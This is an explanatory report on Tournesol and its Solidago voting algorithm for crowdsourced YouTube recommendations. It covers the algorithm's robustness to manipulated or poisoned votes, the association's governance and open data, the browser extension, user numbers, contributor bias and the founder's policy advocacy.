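In *Solidago*, Hoang and colleagues tested the software on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They varied the share of trustworthy users and repeated the test on 100 sets of simulated data, each generated from a different random seed. They found that strict limits on each person's influence protect the scores when many users are untrustworthy, but make them less accurate when most users are honest, because the limits hold back good information along with bad.

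Hoang and colleagues distribute the test files with the software, so anyone can rerun the tests with different settings. The files include a separate experiment on engagement bias, which can arise when the most active users have different preferences from everyone else. Simulations are useful for choosing settings, but simulated attackers only follow the strategies that researchers give them, while real attackers can read Tournesol's open-source code and look for better ones.

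### Attacks and biases that the guarantees do not cover

Solidago's limits apply per unit of voting right, so they offer little protection against someone who controls many trusted accounts. Suppose 100 fully trusted contributors each give a video a score of 1, and an attacker buys or hacks 25 other trusted accounts. The attacker can lower the video's displayed score from 71 to 0 by scoring it far below zero. Promoting a video takes more accounts. An attacker with 50 trusted accounts could raise an otherwise unrated video to about 78. Hoang and colleagues warned in 2021 that someone might hack a trusted email domain and create fake accounts there, which would give an attacker many trusted accounts at once.

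No method of combining votes can withstand attackers who hold most of the voting rights. Even a minority can be hard to resist when honest people disagree strongly, because an attacker's votes may look like an unusual but sincere opinion. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues studied systems that learn a model for each user together with a shared one. They proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only supply false data can do as much harm as one who sends arbitrary updates directly. The known limits on defending against arbitrary updates therefore also apply to false data. An attacker might be able to manipulate a platform like Tournesol by submitting misleading comparisons, without breaking into its software.

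Honest contributors can also skew the scores. Hoang and colleagues expected young, technologically skilled men to be overrepresented, and in 2021 they were looking into giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. They also considered giving experts more weight on technical subjects such as vaccination. The default version of Solidago does neither. According to Tournesol's documentation, its only inputs about the users themselves are whether they start out trusted and who has vouched for whom. The global scores will therefore reflect any blind spot that most trusted contributors share.

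## How the association runs the platform and how many people use it

Tournesol's algorithms need a steady supply of comparisons, and a small nonprofit has to find the people who make them.

### Who runs Tournesol

The Tournesol Association runs the site. The white paper and *Solidago* both place it in Switzerland, and neither lists a French branch. VentureBeat at one point calls it the "Tournesol Foundation", but Hoang calls it an "association" in the same article. Under Swiss law, a foundation has no members, while an association's highest authority is the general meeting of its members.

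Hoang leads the organization. An undated biography in the online magazine Polytechnique Insights lists him as president, and the byline of his 2026 column there, *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, lists him as executive director. He also heads Calicarpa, a company that offers training and advice on machine learning security, according to MyPodcastData.

The project seems to have moved away from EPFL over time. Hoang listed EPFL as an affiliation in the white paper but not in *Solidago*, where only two of the nine authors listed it. Six listed only the association, though an affiliation doesn't show that someone draws a salary.

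Volunteers wrote much of the early code. EPFL also contributed, as did the tech startups PolyConseil and Kleis through their "Tech for Good" program, according to VentureBeat. In 2021 the association was looking for money to hire developers. In 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed three ways to donate: the crowdfunding site KissKissBankBank, PayPal and a page on Tournesol's own site. Neither the white paper nor *Solidago* gives the association's yearly income or number of paid staff, so it is unclear how much it receives in donations or whether it ever hired those developers.

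Hoang and colleagues report that in 2024 Tournesol's server had a four-core processor and no graphics chip, and took 40 minutes to compute the scores. Contributors therefore could not see right away how a new comparison affected them.

In 2021 anyone could read nearly all the team's discussions of bugs and new features. Solidago also gives some weight to untrusted accounts because users asked for it. But the developers choose the numbers that determine how far one vote can move a score. In *Solidago*, they say they picked these numbers by looking at graphs of the resulting scores, and they mention no vote among contributors or members. This fits poorly with the project's aim of letting communities govern algorithms.

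### What the association gives away

Tournesol publishes the platform's source code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Ecosyste.ms counted 318 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 46 copies of the code in June 2024. By March 2025 there were 344 stars and 49 copies.

Hoang and colleagues also distribute Solidago as a separate package under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3 or later. Others can build it into their own products, including commercial ones, but if they distribute a modified version of Solidago, they must share their changes under the same license. Few people seem to have tried the package, as Ecosyste.ms recorded 53 downloads in one month in mid-2024, some of which may have come from automated systems.

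The public comparisons are free to download too. In 2021 the association released them under a Creative Commons license (CC BY-SA) that requires users to credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Hoang and colleagues asked people not to use the data for purposes such as targeting ads, but this is not a condition of the license, which allows commercial use.

The public file leaves out private ratings. Contributors choose whether to rate each video publicly or privately, and a comparison becomes public only if the contributor has rated both videos publicly. If someone privately rates a video that criticizes their employer and compares it with ten others, all ten comparisons stay out of the file, even if they rated the other videos publicly. Private ratings still affect the global scores, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce those scores from the public data.

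The scores could also reveal something about the private ratings. Solidago does not provide differential privacy, a guarantee that published results barely depend on any one person's data. Someone watching a video with few ratings might see its score change when no new public comparison had appeared.

Most of the visible research on the data comes from the project itself, and studies by outside researchers are hard to find. In *Solidago*, for example, Hoang and colleagues took 484 frequently compared videos from the public dataset and changed the quantile used to combine scores. Videos on politics and on divisive subjects such as eating meat were among those whose ranks changed most.

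### What the browser extension does

Comparing videos takes effort, which the white paper proposed to reduce by asking people about videos they had just watched. The extension lets users make these comparisons without leaving YouTube. It puts Tournesol's recommendations on the home page and adds buttons below each video, according to Tournesol's 2024 Firefox listing for the extension. One saves the video for later, and another opens the comparison slider. Users can also right-click a video anywhere on YouTube to save it. By April 2025 they could also import their YouTube viewing history, according to Tournesol's Chrome listing.

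To do this, the extension needs permission to read data on YouTube and Tournesol pages and to follow the browser's navigation. It doesn't change how YouTube's own algorithm chooses videos.

Phone users have fewer options. Tournesol began developing a mobile app that supported only Android, but archived the code in September 2024, making it read-only. On the Slovak version of the extension's Mozilla review page, two reviewers asked for an Android version, one of them to get some distance from the YouTube app. Tournesol had also archived the code for a Twitter bot by June 2024.

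### How many people use Tournesol

*Solidago*, published by Hoang and colleagues in September 2024, gives the broadest figures: more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. The extension provides a more recent series of figures.

| Date | Browser | Users of the extension |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Chrome | 4,000 |
| October 2025 | Firefox | 1,916 |
| April 2026 | Chrome | More than 4,000 |
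| May 2026 | Firefox | 1,707 |
| June 2026 | Chrome | 3,000 |

Tournesol's Firefox extension lost about 11% of its users in seven months, falling to the 1,707 shown on its May 2026 listing. The Chrome figures are harder to interpret because they are rounded. Chromeboard, a site that tracks Chrome extensions, showed more than 4,000 users in April 2026. In June, another tracker, ExtScope, showed 3,000, down by 1,000 in 30 days. If the store rounds down to the nearest thousand, losing a few dozen users could produce the same drop.

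These numbers don't measure participation, since people can use the extension without an account and never compare anything. The figure of 10,000 "active users" is also hard to interpret, because *Solidago* does not define the term and states elsewhere that most people are not very active on the platform. The totals work out to about 19 comparisons per active user. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video has appeared in about 11 comparisons.

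Tournesol has little English-language activity. *Tournesol (English)*, a forum that Tournesol users run on the Reddit-like network Lemmy, published roughly weekly counts in 2024. Tournesol had comparisons for about 11,700 English videos, around a third of the total that *Solidago* reports. Each week, between 6 and 29 newly released English videos received their first comparisons. Contributors also added older videos, and the total grew by 40 in each of the two weeks for which the forum counted both new and older additions. Over the period the posts cover, the number of compared English videos less than a year old fell from 2,333 to 1,802.

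At that rate, the site can cover only a small fraction of what appears on YouTube. Several of the forum's posts recommended an old video because none of the week's new ones had enough comparisons.

### Whose judgments the scores reflect

A few contributors supplied most of the ratings in the white paper's 2021 data, and most supplied very few. The project's builders were among the contributors. The white paper contrasts how two accounts, "le_science4all" and "aidjango", used the sliders. Their names match Hoang's YouTube channel and his coauthor Aidan Jungo.

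Tournesol limits how much each person can influence a video's score, so no one can outvote everyone else just by making thousands of comparisons. Active contributors still decide which videos get a score, and Solidago uses the most active trusted contributors as the reference group for everyone's scale.

Very few people have compared many of the videos. The moderator who introduced *Tournesol (English)* had made about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, and was the only person to have compared about half of them. In *Solidago*'s analysis of the public data, 484 videos had at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors, equivalent to about 1.4% of the videos on the site.

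A video can be recommended with far less support than that. Tournesol recommends videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Hoang and colleagues calculate that two contributors can lift a video only to about 19.6, even if their votes count in full, so at least three must take part. *Tournesol (English)* lists one video that scored 24 after seven comparisons by four people, and another that scored 41 with six contributors. The documented settings should not allow either score, because their 20% quantile gives high votes a quarter of the weight of low ones, so six people could not lift a video above about 15. The live site must therefore have given high votes more weight in 2024, which would make it easier for a small group to promote a video.

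The founders wanted contributors to judge what algorithms should stop recommending as well as what they should promote, but contributors mostly rate videos they consider good. An unrated video gets a score of zero whether it is a harmless cat clip or dangerous medical advice, so the database is more useful for finding good videos than for identifying harmful ones.

Less is known about the contributors. The white paper expected young, technical men to dominate, but it has no demographic breakdown to test this. Three years later, *Solidago* still only suspects "large biases" among contributors. Both papers propose ways to improve participation and the data, and progress on these was mixed by September 2024.

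| Problem | Proposed remedy | Status in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Many real people lack a trusted email address | Let other users vouch for them | In use |
| People use the slider differently | Put their scores on a common scale | In use |
| Some groups are underrepresented | Give their members more weight, or predict how absent people would vote | Future work |
| Expertise carries no extra weight | Certify experts, perhaps through bodies such as the UN's climate panel | Future work |
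| Most people contribute little | Let them delegate their votes | Future work |
| Contributors may choose uninformative pairs | Have software suggest which videos to compare | Mostly future work |

Tournesol has not yet implemented the remedies that would change who has a say, which are also the hardest to secure. If it gave more weight to an underrepresented group, attackers would have a reason to claim membership. Checking such claims would require more personal information, which many contributors may not want to provide. The expertise problem has also existed as long as the site. In 2021, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* described the database as a collection of expert judgments, although anyone can contribute.

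### Press coverage and doubts about the crowd

A VentureBeat article from around March 2022 presents Tournesol as a response to YouTube's failings, but questions whether crowds are good at recommending content. It cites research on Reddit-style voting in which a single extra upvote led more people to upvote. Sean Taylor, a Facebook social scientist who coauthored a major study of the effect, suggested that people treat upvotes as a sign of quality when they are unsure what to think.

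Tournesol hides other people's votes during a comparison, which removes the most direct cause of this snowball effect. But in 2021 the extension displayed a video's global score beside YouTube's like and dislike counts, so contributors could still see others' opinions before giving their own.

The article also warns that people with a strong cause may be the most eager to sign up, and that those without a suitable computer may be left out. It cites a study in which an algorithm made less relevant movie suggestions for women because more of the ratings it used came from men. Hoang acknowledged these problems but considered crowdsourcing a sensible replacement for systems that companies design to sell ads. His criticism of the companies' motives is fair, but a crowd with no financial motive can still be unrepresentative.

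He was blunt about the shortage of contributors, telling VentureBeat that the lack of data was "by far" the main limitation.

### Hoang's public advocacy

Hoang had an audience on his French-language channel, Science4All, long before Tournesol had users. Polytechnique Insights reports that it has more than 220,000 subscribers, over 20 times the number of active users in *Solidago*. The channel is an obvious way to recruit contributors, although its viewers are unlikely to be representative of YouTube's audience.

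His books include *The Equation of Knowledge*, *Turing à la plage* (with Rachid Guerraoui) and *Le fabuleux chantier* (with El Mahdi El Mhamdi), according to the SICT Doctoral School. The last, published in 2019, argues that large-scale algorithms will inevitably have harmful side effects unless society invests heavily in making them beneficial. Both coauthors also worked with Hoang on the voting research behind Tournesol.

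Hoang told VentureBeat that regulatory efforts such as the European Union's AI Act and the Social Media NUDGE Act, a US bill, did not go far enough and might not succeed. The draft AI Act would have restricted systems that manipulate people to their detriment, and the NUDGE Act aimed to slow the spread of harmful content. Later drafts of the AI Act had softened its language on recommenders, and the US bill had stalled. Hoang argued that even people who avoid social media have a stake in what recommenders show everyone else.

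Hoang returned to the subject in his 2026 column. He discusses the European Commission's February 2026 action against TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act over the app's addictive design. He also describes a California lawsuit that accuses Meta and YouTube of engineering addiction, partly through their recommenders. The suit treats recommendation as more than hosting other people's content, which matters because the law often protects companies from liability for what their users post.

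Hoang has made his case mainly through interviews, columns, books and videos. His best-known interventions include no parliamentary hearing or official submission. But similar ideas have reached French policy circles. Alombert (2024) argued in *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a note for France's national digital council, that governments should change how platforms work before trying to control how citizens use them. Alombert favored "citizen recommendation" algorithms and unbundling social networks so that outside providers could supply functions such as recommendation.

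### Whether large platforms have used the scores

There is no sign that YouTube or any other large platform has used Tournesol's scores. In 2022, Hoang said persuading companies was a challenge for later, once Tournesol had proved good at identifying top content. In 2024, *Solidago* reported that the software was running on Tournesol's own website.

Unbundling could be another route, because it would let users choose Tournesol's recommendations without YouTube having to adopt them for everyone. For now, the extension offers this choice to the few thousand people who have installed it.
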